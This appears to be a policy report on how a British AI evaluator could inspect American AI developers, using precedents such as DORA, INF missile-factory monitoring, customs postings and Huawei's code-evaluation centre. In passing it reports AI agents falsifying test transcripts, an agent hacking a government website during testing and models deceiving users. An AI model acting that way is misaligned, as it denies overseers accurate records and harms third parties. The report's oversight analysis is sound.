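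In May 2025, after an executive order, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced visits abroad (Eglovitch and Mezher, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*, 2025). The plan extends the pilot to other countries and to plants that make food and medical devices (Walsh, Petrikovsky and Claud, 2025). The FDA also planned to clarify that its investigators must refuse travel and lodging from the companies they inspect (Daily Intake, *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities*, 2025).

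AISI could easily copy the rule on travel and lodging. It could pay for its evaluators' flights, housing and computing, so that they wouldn't rely on the developer to cover these costs.

Surprise visits would be harder to copy and less useful. An evaluator who arrives unannounced at a developer still needs an engineer to open an account and find the right training run. Records can also change before she arrives, and at OpenAI the agents falsified some transcripts. Continuous access to logs that neither staff nor models can alter would protect against this better than a surprise visit. A long placement would give some of the same protection, because a company cannot easily prepare for an evaluator who is there every day.

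#### Relying on another country's inspectors

The United States and the EU avoid many inspections of drug plants through mutual recognition, under which each accepts the other's inspection reports instead of sending its own staff. For example, an FDA official can read the Italian authority's report to find out whether a plant in Italy is clean. This frees FDA investigators to inspect plants in countries with weaker oversight. Each side keeps the right to inspect for itself.

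The United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but its provisions on medicines never took full effect. The two sides began again in 2014 and adopted a new text in 2017. The FDA assessed each EU country's inspectorate separately, including by studying its laws and inspection reports and observing audits of its work. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and all 28 by July 2019. Britain, one of the first eight, now has its own agreement with the United States.

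An AI version of the medicines agreement would let AISI rely on CAISI's tests of American models. The medicines agreement works because inspectors in Rome and Washington look for much the same faults and can check each other's methods. AISI and CAISI are not yet that closely aligned, as their differing cyber results for o1 showed. They would first have to agree on common tasks and scoring rules.

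Another obstacle is that the United States might withhold CAISI's most alarming findings for security reasons, whereas Italy has little reason to hide a dirty pharmaceutical plant from the United States.

### How EU overseers can inspect technology suppliers abroad

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the closest of these precedents to AI evaluation, because it concerns technology companies with headquarters in the United States. It has applied since January 2025 and aims to prevent a failure at one supplier, such as a cloud company, from disabling many banks at once. Three EU financial authorities, which supervise banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly decide which suppliers are critical. One of the three becomes each critical supplier's Lead Overseer.

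An EU bank may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of being designated critical. The overseer can demand information from the subsidiary even when the data are stored elsewhere, according to an agreement between EU and British financial regulators, the FCA's *Memorandum of Understanding on cooperation, exchange of information and coordination of oversight*. Under Article 36 of DORA, the overseer may go abroad only if it cannot meet its objectives through the subsidiary or at premises in the EU.

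The law's preamble explains why an overseer might need to inspect sites abroad. ISO Docs' *Preamble 81 To 90, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* reproduces a passage on letting the overseer examine the facilities from which a supplier actually provides or manages its services. For instance, a subsidiary in Luxembourg can send the overseer a plan for recovering from a power failure in Virginia, but inspectors have to go there to find out whether the night shift can follow it.

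#### The conditions and the powers

According to the text on EUR-Lex, an inspection outside the Union must meet all of these conditions:

- The overseer considers the inspection necessary to carry out its duties fully and effectively.
- The inspection relates directly to technology services for financial companies in the EU.
- The supplier consents.
- The overseer has officially notified the relevant foreign authority, and that authority has raised no objection.

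Under DORA, the supplier and the host state can each veto an inspection, but the host does not have to give formal approval. A company's invitation is therefore not enough, because the host must at least have the chance to object. International law leaves unclear whether an invitation would be enough for AI evaluators.

The overseer also has fewer powers abroad than at home:

| Power | Inside the EU | Outside the EU |
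|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Examine and copy records | Yes | Yes |
| Interview people who agree to it | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises | Yes | Yes |
| Summon company representatives to explain | Yes | No |
| Request telephone and data traffic records | Yes | No |
| Seal premises or records | Yes | No |

The powers that inspectors lack abroad are mostly those similar to police powers. Foreign inspectors in Virginia could read an incident report and talk to a willing engineer, but they could not seal the company's records room.

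#### If the supplier or the host refuses

If the overseer cannot inspect, it must work from the facts and documents it has. It must also record and explain the consequences of being unable to inspect, and take them into account in its recommendations to the supplier. For instance, if it could not establish whether a backup system in Virginia works, it could recommend that the supplier rely less on that system.

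A supplier that ignores a demand for information or resists an inspection inside the EU faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. The overseer probably cannot impose this penalty for refusing an inspection outside the EU, because the law requires the supplier's consent for one. But national regulators can require banks to suspend or end their use of a supplier that has not dealt with its risks, and a bank told to find a new cloud provider would put more pressure on the supplier than the penalty.

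AISI could adopt a version of the fallback without a new law. When a developer or the American government withholds a model, AISI could publish what it was unable to test and what remains unknown as a result. This would require a change of policy, because ministers have so far declined to confirm which models AISI receives. It might also annoy the developers whose goodwill AISI depends on. But refusing access would then slightly damage the refuser's public reputation, and hospitals and banks would know that nobody in Britain had checked the model.

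#### The arrangement with Britain

Article 36 requires the EU authorities to agree on procedures with their counterparts abroad. They signed such an arrangement with British regulators in January 2026 (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities and UK financial regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026). The arrangement is not legally binding, but its details would suit an agreement on AI evaluators.

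EU inspectors who want to visit a supplier in Britain must give the British regulators at least six weeks' notice, or three if the matter is urgent. The notice states the legal basis, purpose and dates of the visit and names everyone taking part. If the regulators do not respond within 15 business days, the EU side may treat their silence as consent. That is three weeks, so in an urgent case the British regulators could take the whole notice period to decide. The rule on silence does not apply when British inspectors want to visit the EU.

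The regulators can refuse to cooperate if helping would break their own law, impose an undue burden or harm the public interest. They must keep what they learn confidential and generally need written permission to pass sensitive material to anyone else. If the law requires the recipient to disclose material and the regulator that supplied it objects, the recipient must take reasonable steps to resist disclosure. An American developer would want AISI to make a similar promise about freedom of information requests.

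The rule on silence applies only to suppliers that both sides have designated as critical. Britain had not designated any by early 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. For other suppliers, the British financial regulators are not the relevant authority, and their silence has no effect. They promise only to help the EU side find the right authority, or to tell it that none exists.

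An AI evaluator would face the same difficulty in the United States. CAISI is the obvious body to notify, but it does not regulate developers and may have no power to object on the government's behalf. The Commerce Department controls exports, the State Department controls visas, and the White House has asked developers to hold models back. An agreement would need to name one office whose response, or failure to respond, would count for all of them.

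#### What the overseers have done so far

On 18 November 2025 the EU authorities published their first list of critical suppliers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The 19 names include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. According to PwC Legal, these three are listed through European arms, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited. The European Banking Authority became Lead Overseer for all 19 (PwC Legal, *Joint Committee of the ESAs Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

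The European Supervisory Authorities planned their first examinations for 2026, according to GRC Report's *ESAs Set Out 2026 Agenda with Focus on DORA Oversight, Consumer Protection*. No inspection outside the EU has become public, so it is unknown whether Amazon would admit EU inspectors to a data centre in Virginia or whether the American government would object.

The EU also seems to have no arrangement with an American authority. Before making one, EU authorities must check that the foreign body protects confidential information to the standard EU law requires. A list published by EIOPA, the EU insurance authority, shows only British regulators as having passed this check. Article 36 does not require an arrangement for a visit, but without one the overseer would have to negotiate the practical details from scratch.

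AI developers may soon join the list, though neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on it yet. In December 2026 Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said that AI companies were interested in joining the regime and would probably meet the criteria in future, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. A company can also apply to join, for a fee of €50,000. For now, DORA affects developers mainly through their contracts. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* explains that European banks must write audit and inspection rights into agreements with technology suppliers, and that the regulators' July 2026 statement on frontier AI placed no new duties on the developers themselves.

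Designation would let officials into a developer's buildings to check, for example, whether a bank's AI service would survive a cyberattack or an outage. But Article 36 requires inspections to relate directly to services for financial companies, so officials could hardly use it to examine whether an unreleased model can help design a virus.

### Inspecting without an agreed standard

These inspectors can say precisely what is wrong. Suppose a drug's specification requires each tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose. An FDA investigator who finds a batch at 88%, released without a second test, can name the rule that the plant broke. The company may dispute the measurement, but it cannot claim that there is no agreed standard for the tablet's strength.

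An AI evaluator has few rules of this kind. Suppose she finds that a model deceives its user in 2% of runs on one test, and that the developer saw the result and decided to release the model. There is no agreed standard for judging whether 2% is too high, whether the test represents ordinary use, or what the developer should have done next. She can report the facts, but the developer can answer that its own experts weighed them differently. Her government would then have to judge between two scientific opinions, one of them from its own employee.

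Agreed standards also protect the company being inspected. A Chinese audit firm knows that American inspectors will ask for the evidence behind an audit opinion, so the firm can recognize when a question goes beyond that. Without a standard, an AI developer and its host government cannot easily tell a legitimate request from curiosity about trade secrets. An agreement therefore has to list what evaluators may see more carefully when the standard is less settled.

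The developer's published safety policy could fill part of the gap. If a company promises to run certain tests before each release, report the results to senior managers and protect its weights in specified ways, an evaluator can check whether it did so. This resembles an auditor's work and does not require anyone to decide how much deception is acceptable. According to Mowshowitz, none of OpenAI's four assessments of November 2026 includes such a check. However, the company writes the policy and can weaken it. The EU's Code of Practice is less vulnerable to this because a signatory cannot change the text alone.

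PCAOB inspectors review auditors' work and leave the auditors to check companies' accounts. This approach would work for AI even without a full standard. A British official could examine how a private evaluator such as Apollo Research tested OpenAI's models, including whether it had enough access to support its conclusions. The official would see less of OpenAI's technology than Apollo did, so OpenAI might be more willing to admit her. OpenAI would still have to let Apollo share its files with her.

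The other feature is delayed publication. The board keeps its criticisms of an auditor's quality controls private for 12 months while the firm fixes the problems. If the firm fails to fix them in that time, the board publishes the criticisms, as it did for five firms in May 2025. A developer might accept a foreign evaluator more readily if it had time to fix faults before they were made public, and the prospect of publication would give it a reason to fix them. Twelve months is too long for AI, because a developer may replace a model sooner, and a flaw that lets a model attack hospitals could not be left for even a few weeks. A workable version would need shorter deadlines for more dangerous faults.

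## When have officials of one state worked inside another state's facilities?

Some states have kept officials at another country's facilities for years, unlike auditors and drug inspectors, who leave when an inspection ends. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory from 1988 to 2009, and American customs officers work in foreign ports and airports. In each case the host government agreed to the posting and limited what the visitors could do or see. The missile inspectors, for example, could not enter the factory. The closest match to an evaluator inside an AI developer is a foreign officer working in an American defence office. Before the officer arrives, the hosts decide in writing which secrets they may share with him.

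### Living at a missile factory's gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk, in a closed city near the Urals, had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters and railcars, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history. An American watching a train leave could not tell which missile it carried. The clearest differences were inside the canister, where the SS-25 had three stages rather than two and its second stage was 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's.

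The treaty therefore let each side keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. On 2 July 1988 a team of 24 Americans went to Votkinsk, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a plant in Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. The Soviet team had less to look for, because Hercules had stopped making those motors in 1987. The United States chose Magna so that each country would host the other's inspectors.

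The inspectors could patrol the fence and watch the exits. The treaty's inspection protocol allowed each plant one main gate, called the portal, and at most two other exits. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, contains the detailed rules. The Federation of American Scientists publishes both documents. At Votkinsk, the Soviets had to give 30 minutes' notice before a long vehicle reached the portal. The vehicle's size and what the Soviets declared was inside determined what the Americans could do next.

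| What left Votkinsk | What the American inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A railcar or lorry with less than 14 metres of length to hold cargo | Measure it from outside, then let it pass |
| A longer vehicle, declared to hold no missile as large as an SS-20 | Look inside; the Soviets had to show that any large covered object was not an SS-20 |
| A longer vehicle, declared to hold such a missile | Look inside, measure the canister and X-ray part of its contents; eight times a year, have a canister opened |

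The rule on covered objects put the burden of proof on the factory without requiring it to reveal everything it shipped. An agreement on AI could do the same. For example, a developer could hide part of its training data from a British evaluator as long as it showed her by some other means that the hidden data contained no instructions for making pathogens.

The Soviets also controlled what equipment the Americans brought. The memorandum lists the permitted items by maker and model, including the computers and printers. Soviet officials checked each delivery against the list, watched the Americans install the equipment and received the operating manuals. If a device could do anything unrelated to the treaty, the Americans had to remove it.

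A developer would want to check an evaluator's software in the same way before it ran near a model's weights. This would be harder to accept for AI tests than it was for X-ray machines, because a developer that reads the test questions can train its model to pass them. Knowing how the scanner worked did not help the Soviets turn a two-stage missile into a three-stage one.

### Immunity, confinement and reporting

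The inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats, and their homes, offices and papers were inviolable. But each government could reject any proposed resident inspector within 20 days, and the protocol did not require it to give a reason. If the host government determined that an inspector had broken the rules, the inspecting side had to take him home immediately. The inspecting side also paid for its team's food and lodging.

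The inspectors had immunity but could not move freely. The protocol allowed leisure trips within 50 kilometres of the site, with the escorts' permission. In a letter included in another chapter published by the Federation of American Scientists, Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who joined the American team in February 1991, described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. She wrote that they had to ask 24 hours ahead to leave, that the Soviets often refused, and that an escort came on every trip. Inspectors also spent 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic from the plant.

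This confinement did little harm at Votkinsk, because the inspectors worked at the gate. But it would defeat much of the purpose of placing an evaluator inside an AI developer, since a main reason to send one is to talk to the people who trained the model.

Within three days of the end of each month, the leader of the inspection team gave the host a short, factual report in English and Russian on the number of missile-carrying vehicles that had left and any measurements taken. The host could add comments but had no right to remove anything.

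The protocol barred inspectors from disclosing what they learned without their own government's permission, so an American at Votkinsk needed no Soviet approval to tell Washington what he had seen. The Soviet Union protected its secrets by restricting what he could see. AI developers have relied more on restricting what evaluators publish, which would not stop a foreign official from reporting to her own minister. A developer that admits such an official may therefore prefer the Soviet approach of limiting what she sees and letting her report all of it to her government.

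### The dispute over X-rays

The Americans' most intrusive tool was CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar, and it was the last part of the system to be ready. Former inspector Justin Lifflander recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details they might reveal (The Moscow Times, 2015).

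The memorandum limited the image to address the fear about design details. The inspectors could scan only the second stage of the SS-25, with margins of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that area, they could image only two strips, one along the top of the canister and one along the bottom, leaving the middle 139 centimetres hidden. The strips showed where the straight walls of the stage began and ended, which was enough to measure its length. Each pixel covered 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the two missiles' second stages would span about 28 pixels.

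Both sides could check that the scan stayed within these limits instead of relying on trust. Soviet officials put radiation detectors on the railcar, and both sides read them after the scan. If the X-rays had reached beyond the permitted zone, the inspectors had to erase the image and start again while the Soviets watched.

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready. The Soviets disagreed and raised questions about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the factory, and Soviet officials refused to move it to the scanner. The two sides agreed to park it in a building inside the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days while the two governments negotiated.

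The Soviet Defence Ministry fined the factory for late deliveries caused by the delay. According to Lifflander, the Soviets told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay.

On 9 March the Americans used their right to have the canister opened. They looked inside with flashlights and saw three stages, as they would expect in an SS-25. The Soviets then took the railcar away without a scan, and two more missiles left the same day without one. The inspectors objected but could not stop the trains. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990), James Baker, the US secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and officials believed this was the highest-level complaint yet about the treaty.

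Delegations from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the equipment and procedures. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles. Lifflander writes that the United States called the incident an "ambiguity" rather than a violation, which made it easier for both sides to settle.

The right to open a canister did a lot to contain the dispute, because without it the Americans would have had only outside measurements to show that the first missile was legal. An agreement on AI evaluators could include a similar fallback. For example, if a developer objected that a British tool for reading a model's activations might reveal the model's weights, the evaluator could keep querying the model and reading training records while experts examined the tool.

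The memorandum also let a railcar leave unscanned if CargoScan failed and the Americans could not repair it within four hours. If the Soviets had caused the failure, the railcar had to wait. A developer could reasonably ask for the same rule, so that a fault in an evaluator's software could not hold up a release for weeks.

### How the monitoring ended

INF monitoring ended on 31 May 2001, 13 years after the treaty took effect. Both sides would have lost the right to monitor earlier if, after the treaty's second year, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling missiles that looked like the banned ones.

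The Russians left Magna, but the Americans stayed at Votkinsk under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited long-range weapons. START also gave Russia the option to monitor an American plant, but Russia had not used it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). For the next eight years, only the United States kept monitors at a plant in the other country.

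The last 20 American inspectors left on 4 December 2009, as START was about to expire. Accounts differ on who was responsible. The Washington Times (2009) reported that the Obama administration had decided not to seek an agreement that would let them stay. AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cited media reports and experts who said that Washington had asked for an extension and Moscow had refused. The Moscow Times' *START Pact Expires as Negotiators Press On* reported that Russia, which had no monitors in the United States, insisted that any new treaty exclude foreign monitors from its territory.

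The next treaty, New START, replaced the inspectors with advance notice. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left Votkinsk, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspectors at the gate might have noticed missiles that Russia did not report, but they might also have had to leave after the suspension, because their presence depended on Russian consent too.

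Britain would find it hard to offer the United States anything as valuable as access to Magna was to the Soviet Union. It could invite American evaluators to Google DeepMind's head office in London, but the US government can already approach DeepMind's parent company in California. Britain would have to offer something else, such as AISI's tests and expertise, and the United States could decide at any time that it no longer needed them.

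### Why a model has no gate

Missiles are well suited to monitoring at a factory gate because they are too large to hide in a van, they have to leave the factory before an army can use them, and measuring them can help distinguish a banned type from a legal one. An AI model is a set of files that can leave over a network, and no measurement of the files shows whether the model will deceive people. A model can also do harm before it leaves the developer, as the OpenAI agent did when it hacked an Australian government website during testing.

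A gate for AI could still be used for a narrow check, such as whether the model that a developer releases is the one evaluators tested. A program can turn a file of weights into a short code, called a hash, that changes if anyone alters the file. The evaluator would record the hash of the model she tested and compare it with the hash of the released version, without seeing the weights. This would address the problem of developers changing a model during or after its evaluation. But the developer runs the servers that customers use, so the evaluator would need some way to check that the second hash came from those servers. The hashes also wouldn't show how the model acquired a dangerous ability.

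AI training can be spread across countries, and the INF Treaty dealt with a similar problem. Many of the missiles and their support sites were in allied countries that were not parties to the treaty. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections there required those countries' consent.

CargoScan is a more useful precedent for AI than the gate. The two sides first agreed on a question, then limited the instrument to the part of the missile they needed to examine to answer it. An evaluator could similarly run an agreed program on a model's internals that reported only whether it found signs of a hidden trigger, and both sides could check that it had copied nothing else. But researchers can measure a rocket stage far more reliably than they can detect deception in a model.

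### Customs officers in foreign ports

In January 2002, a few months after the 11 September attacks, the United States began posting customs officers to foreign seaports under the Container Security Initiative. The aim was to find weapons of mass destruction in shipping containers before they left for America.

The American officers study information about cargo bound for the United States and pick out containers that look dangerous. They then ask the port's customs service to scan or open those containers. The host's officers carry out the search, often while the Americans watch. The host can decline a request, but the United States can then refuse to let the container aboard a ship bound for an American port.

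The arrangement usually rests on a declaration of principles between the two customs services. The declaration creates few legal obligations, so either side can end a posting without breaking a treaty. The arrangement is reciprocal, and both Canada and Japan have posted officers in American ports.

By September 2007 the programme covered 58 seaports, according to a 2008 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. FreightWaves' *GAO identifies gains, deficiencies in CSI program* reports 203 American customs employees, fewer than four per port even if all of them worked abroad. A small team can cover a busy port because it chooses which containers to examine and leaves the examinations to the host.

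The auditors found that too many employees were on temporary postings. Permanent staff communicated and cooperated better with host governments, which led to fewer unnecessary searches. The finding supports long placements, but it conflicts with the argument for rotating evaluators to keep them from growing too close to a developer. The size of the benefit is also hard to estimate, because GAO had reported in 2005 that weak performance measures made it difficult to compare ports or track the programme's progress.

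In 2013 GAO reported a more serious problem with where the officers were stationed. The programme did not operate at about half of the foreign ports that the US customs agency considered high-risk, while about a fifth of the ports it did cover were lower-risk. The agency had chosen the first 23 ports mainly by the volume of their trade with the United States and had not assessed the risks at foreign ports for this programme since 2005.

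Nextgov's *Lawmakers, DHS Weigh How to Secure Ports Most Vulnerable to WMDs* (2013) reports that some countries with higher-risk ports did not agree to host American officers, and that withdrawing officers from lower-risk ports could have damaged relations with the countries that had accepted them. Better risk assessment would therefore not have fully solved the problem. AISI's evaluators could likewise end up at the developers that welcomed them, which may not be the ones with the most dangerous models, and moving the evaluators later could offend a company that had cooperated. Giving each placement a fixed end date would make it easier to move them.

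The pandemic showed which parts of the work depended on officers being at the port. Officers at many ports began to telework in early 2020, and some ports changed how they coordinated searches, according to HSToday. Officers can study shipping data from anywhere, much as AISI can query a model from London, but it is harder to watch someone open a container remotely.

At a port, the foreign officer chooses what to examine and the host examines it. AISI could use a similar arrangement by sending its own tests to CAISI to run. But a port authority has little reason to hide the contents of someone else's container, and both governments want to keep bombs off ships. A developer and its government may both have reasons to hide a model's abilities from the official who asked for the test.

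### American border officers in Canadian airports

Under preclearance, American border officers check travellers before they leave Canada, so the travellers land in the United States like passengers on a domestic flight. The current rules come from a treaty the two countries signed in 2015 and a Canadian statute, the Preclearance Act, 2016. Both took effect in August 2019, when American officers were working at eight Canadian airports.

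These officers do something that international law would clearly forbid without Canada's consent: they decide, on Canadian soil, who may enter the United States. They can question travellers, search their bags and turn them away. The Canadian statute defines the limits of these powers:

- American officers have no power of arrest. They can detain a suspect, but must hand the person over to Canadian authorities.
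- They must comply with Canadian law, including the Charter of Rights and Freedoms.
- If they want a strip search, they must first ask a Canadian officer to carry it out. They can do it themselves only if no Canadian officer is available in a reasonable time or the Canadian officer declines.
- A traveller can change her mind and leave, although the officers can ask who she is and why she is leaving.

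The treaty is reciprocal, and the statute also provides for Canadian officers to work in the United States. American officers work in designated areas and deal with people and goods bound for the United States, so they have no general access to the airport or its records. Either government can withdraw from the treaty by giving notice, and Canada's parliament could also change the statute.

The legal method used for airport checkpoints could help here, even though a checkpoint has almost nothing in common with a model in training. A British evaluator in San Francisco would depend on separate decisions by the State Department, the Commerce Department and possibly the Justice Department. An American statute could replace much of this with a single set of rules. It could let an approved foreign evaluator see specified technical material without an export licence, exempt her from registering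 as a foreign agent and confirm that she has no power to compel anyone. If Congress wrote the statute clearly enough, the Commerce Department could not override her access with a sudden letter.

Congress would need a reason to pass such a law. Preclearance benefits both countries every day, because it gives Canadian travellers shorter queues on arrival and lets airlines fly to American airports that have no border officers. The benefits to the United States of admitting British evaluators would be less visible, and the companies might lobby against the law.

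### Foreign officers in American defence offices

The US Defense Department regularly hosts allied officers and civilians for months or years. Its Directive 5230.20 of 2005 distinguishes foreign liaison officers, who represent their own governments in dealings with an American command or office, from cooperative programme personnel, who work for a joint project. One such project is the F-35 fighter, whose partner countries post staff to its programme office in Virginia. Cooperative programme personnel take direction from the project's manager and cannot act as their governments' representatives while in that role.

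An AI evaluator would work inside the organisation every day, as an F-35 engineer does, but report to their own government, as a liaison officer does. The Defense Department keeps the two jobs separate partly because someone who helps run a project learns more than a visiting representative, and may not know which of their two employers is entitled to the information.

An international agreement normally sets the general terms of a posting, including who pays and how long it lasts. A separate American document, the delegation of disclosure authority letter, limits what the foreign officer may learn. It specifies the highest classification of material that American staff may share with the officer, which subjects the material may cover, and whether staff may hand over documents or only discuss them. It also lists what they must withhold. An American contact officer supervises the arrangement,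 and anything outside the letter needs new approval.

The letter binds the hosts, so the foreign officer can ask about anything without guessing which questions are improper. His American colleagues are responsible for what they answer. At a developer, a similar letter would protect an engineer who is unsure what he may tell a British official. The table shows what such a letter might contain.

| Subject of the letter | Possible terms for a British evaluator at an American developer |
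|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity | Confidential company records, but no classified American test results |
| Form of access | Queries and reading on company screens; no copies |
| Permitted subjects | One named model, its training records and the decision to release it |
| Excluded subjects | The company's work for American intelligence agencies; unfixed flaws in American government systems |
| Requests for more | A named contact, who must answer within five working days |

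The Defense Department can write its letters alone because it controls the secrets involved. At a developer, some secrets belong to the company and others concern the US government, so both would have to approve the list. If they wrote separate letters, an engineer would have to follow the stricter one on every point.

Exchange postings, in which each country's officer fills a job in the other's forces, are normally mutual, but a liaison officer can serve in the United States without an American going the other way. His own government can end the posting by recalling him, and the Defense Department can end it by withdrawing its approval. The Department can also let him stay but narrow the letter that sets what information he may receive. This is less public than expelling him and may be nearly as effective. A placement agreement could guard against this by requiring the host to tell the sending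 state whenever it reduces an evaluator's access.

These postings also rely on long-standing agreements between allies. Britain and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 1961, so an American office knows how a British officer must store a secret document. The agreement would help with any classified material an evaluator saw, but it was not written for a private company's trade secrets.

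A disclosure letter works best when the people writing it can predict what the visitor will need. An F-35 engineer who works on landing gear needs information about that part, but an evaluator investigating why a model attacked a real company may not know what she needs until she has read the records. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack came up with new questions on their return visits. If their access had been limited to a list written before the first visit, they would probably have been unable to see some of the records that answered those questions.

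## How have governments examined a foreign company's secret code?

Since 2010, British specialists have inspected the source code of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, at a centre that Huawei owns and pays for. They found hundreds of faults, but for years they could not show that the code they read matched the code running in British networks. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because the model they test may differ from the one customers use. Microsoft and Kaspersky have also shown their code to foreign governments, but there is far less public evidence of what those inspections achieved.

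### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Huawei became prominent in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major upgrade of BT's network. In 2010 the company and the British government agreed on how to manage the security risks, and that November the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs, but the centre's first duty was to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

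The centre's staff had to be British nationals with the same security clearance as intelligence officers. GCHQ sponsored the clearances, which typically took six months, and new recruits worked under escort until they were cleared. The centre grew from 25 people in 2014 to 39 in 2020. When the centre needed a new director in 2015, Huawei drafted the job description, a GCHQ official chaired the interviews and Huawei ratified the choice in Shenzhen.

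In 2013, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee doubted that the centre was independent enough of Huawei's headquarters. According to the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the committee recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff, or at least that the government strengthen oversight. The government chose stronger oversight after its review concluded that a centre within Huawei was the best way to keep complete access to the company's products, code and engineers.

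The resulting oversight board first met in 2014. Its chair was GCHQ's head of cyber security, who later ran the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from Huawei, government departments and network operators. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

The board also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei was not interfering. Their first audit identified no major concerns but found that Huawei's British managers had been setting the annual bonuses of the people who looked for faults in Huawei's products. The board rated this a low risk and had the centre's own managers review the bonuses from then on.

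The centre normally reported a flaw to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was nationally significant, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while Britain protected its networks. The board's *Annual Report 2020* records that this happened in 2019. A British evaluator using a company laptop in San Francisco would find it much harder to keep a flaw from the company.

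### Why the code did not match

A process called a build converts source code into the binary that equipment runs. The Banbury staff mainly read source code. If Huawei had built the installed binary from different source code, the staff could have missed whatever that code contained.

To rule this out, the centre wanted to build each product itself from the source code and compare the result with the version Huawei distributed. The two binaries had to be equivalent, but not necessarily identical. Equivalence would show only that the staff had read the right code, not that the code was safe.

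The centre's first difficulty was that Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only part of the source code. Huawei sent all the code again in 2017, finishing three months early. The board's *Annual Report 2018* notes that every new package contained more code than before.

The second was that Huawei itself could not reliably build the same product twice. The board's *Annual Report 2019* describes build computers that still held leftovers from earlier builds, and tools that could produce different results from the same code. By early 2018 the centre and Huawei had achieved a repeatable build of one product, but no British operator could install it because it depended on software versions that the operators' networks could not support.

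In its 2015 and 2016 reports, the board concluded that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. From 2018 it gave only "limited assurance", because it could not trace the code the centre had examined to the software in use. It was also worried that Huawei's products used an outside supplier's operating system that would lose normal support in 2020, while the products would stay in use for longer.

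Huawei's software had not necessarily got worse when the board's confidence fell. The government had been demanding better control of the code since 2010, and in 2016 the centre described many of the same problems in a report that Huawei rejected. The board's earlier confidence therefore probably rested on a link between source code and binary that nobody had verified.

The table shows the centre's later progress.

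| Year of work | Products evaluated | Matching | Board's overall view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | One product built repeatably | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | No further product confirmed | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met the requirement | No overall improvement in software quality |

Even in 2019, matching was a special project for each product rather than a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC doubted that it would last.

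### What the inspections found and changed

The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. Many were basic mistakes, such as default passwords and weak encryption.

The centre also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station. The older one contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common security library, in four versions. Huawei had cut this to six in the newer one, which still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

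The same review showed why inspectors need to examine the binary as well as the source code. Huawei's rules told programmers to use safe versions of certain memory functions. But in some places the code redefined a "safe" function to call the unsafe one. Someone who searched the source code only for function names would have thought the programmers were following the rules.

The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects. This is limited reassurance, because a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake and attackers can exploit either.

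The inspections led Huawei to fix individual faults but had less effect on how it made its software. The board's *Annual Report 2021* records that during 2020 the company effectively fixed every vulnerability the centre reported. In one case the NCSC had required Huawei to rewrite code that was too poor to patch. In 2018 the company promised to spend $2 billion over five years to improve its engineering, but the 2021 report found that its software was no closer to the quality the NCSC expected.

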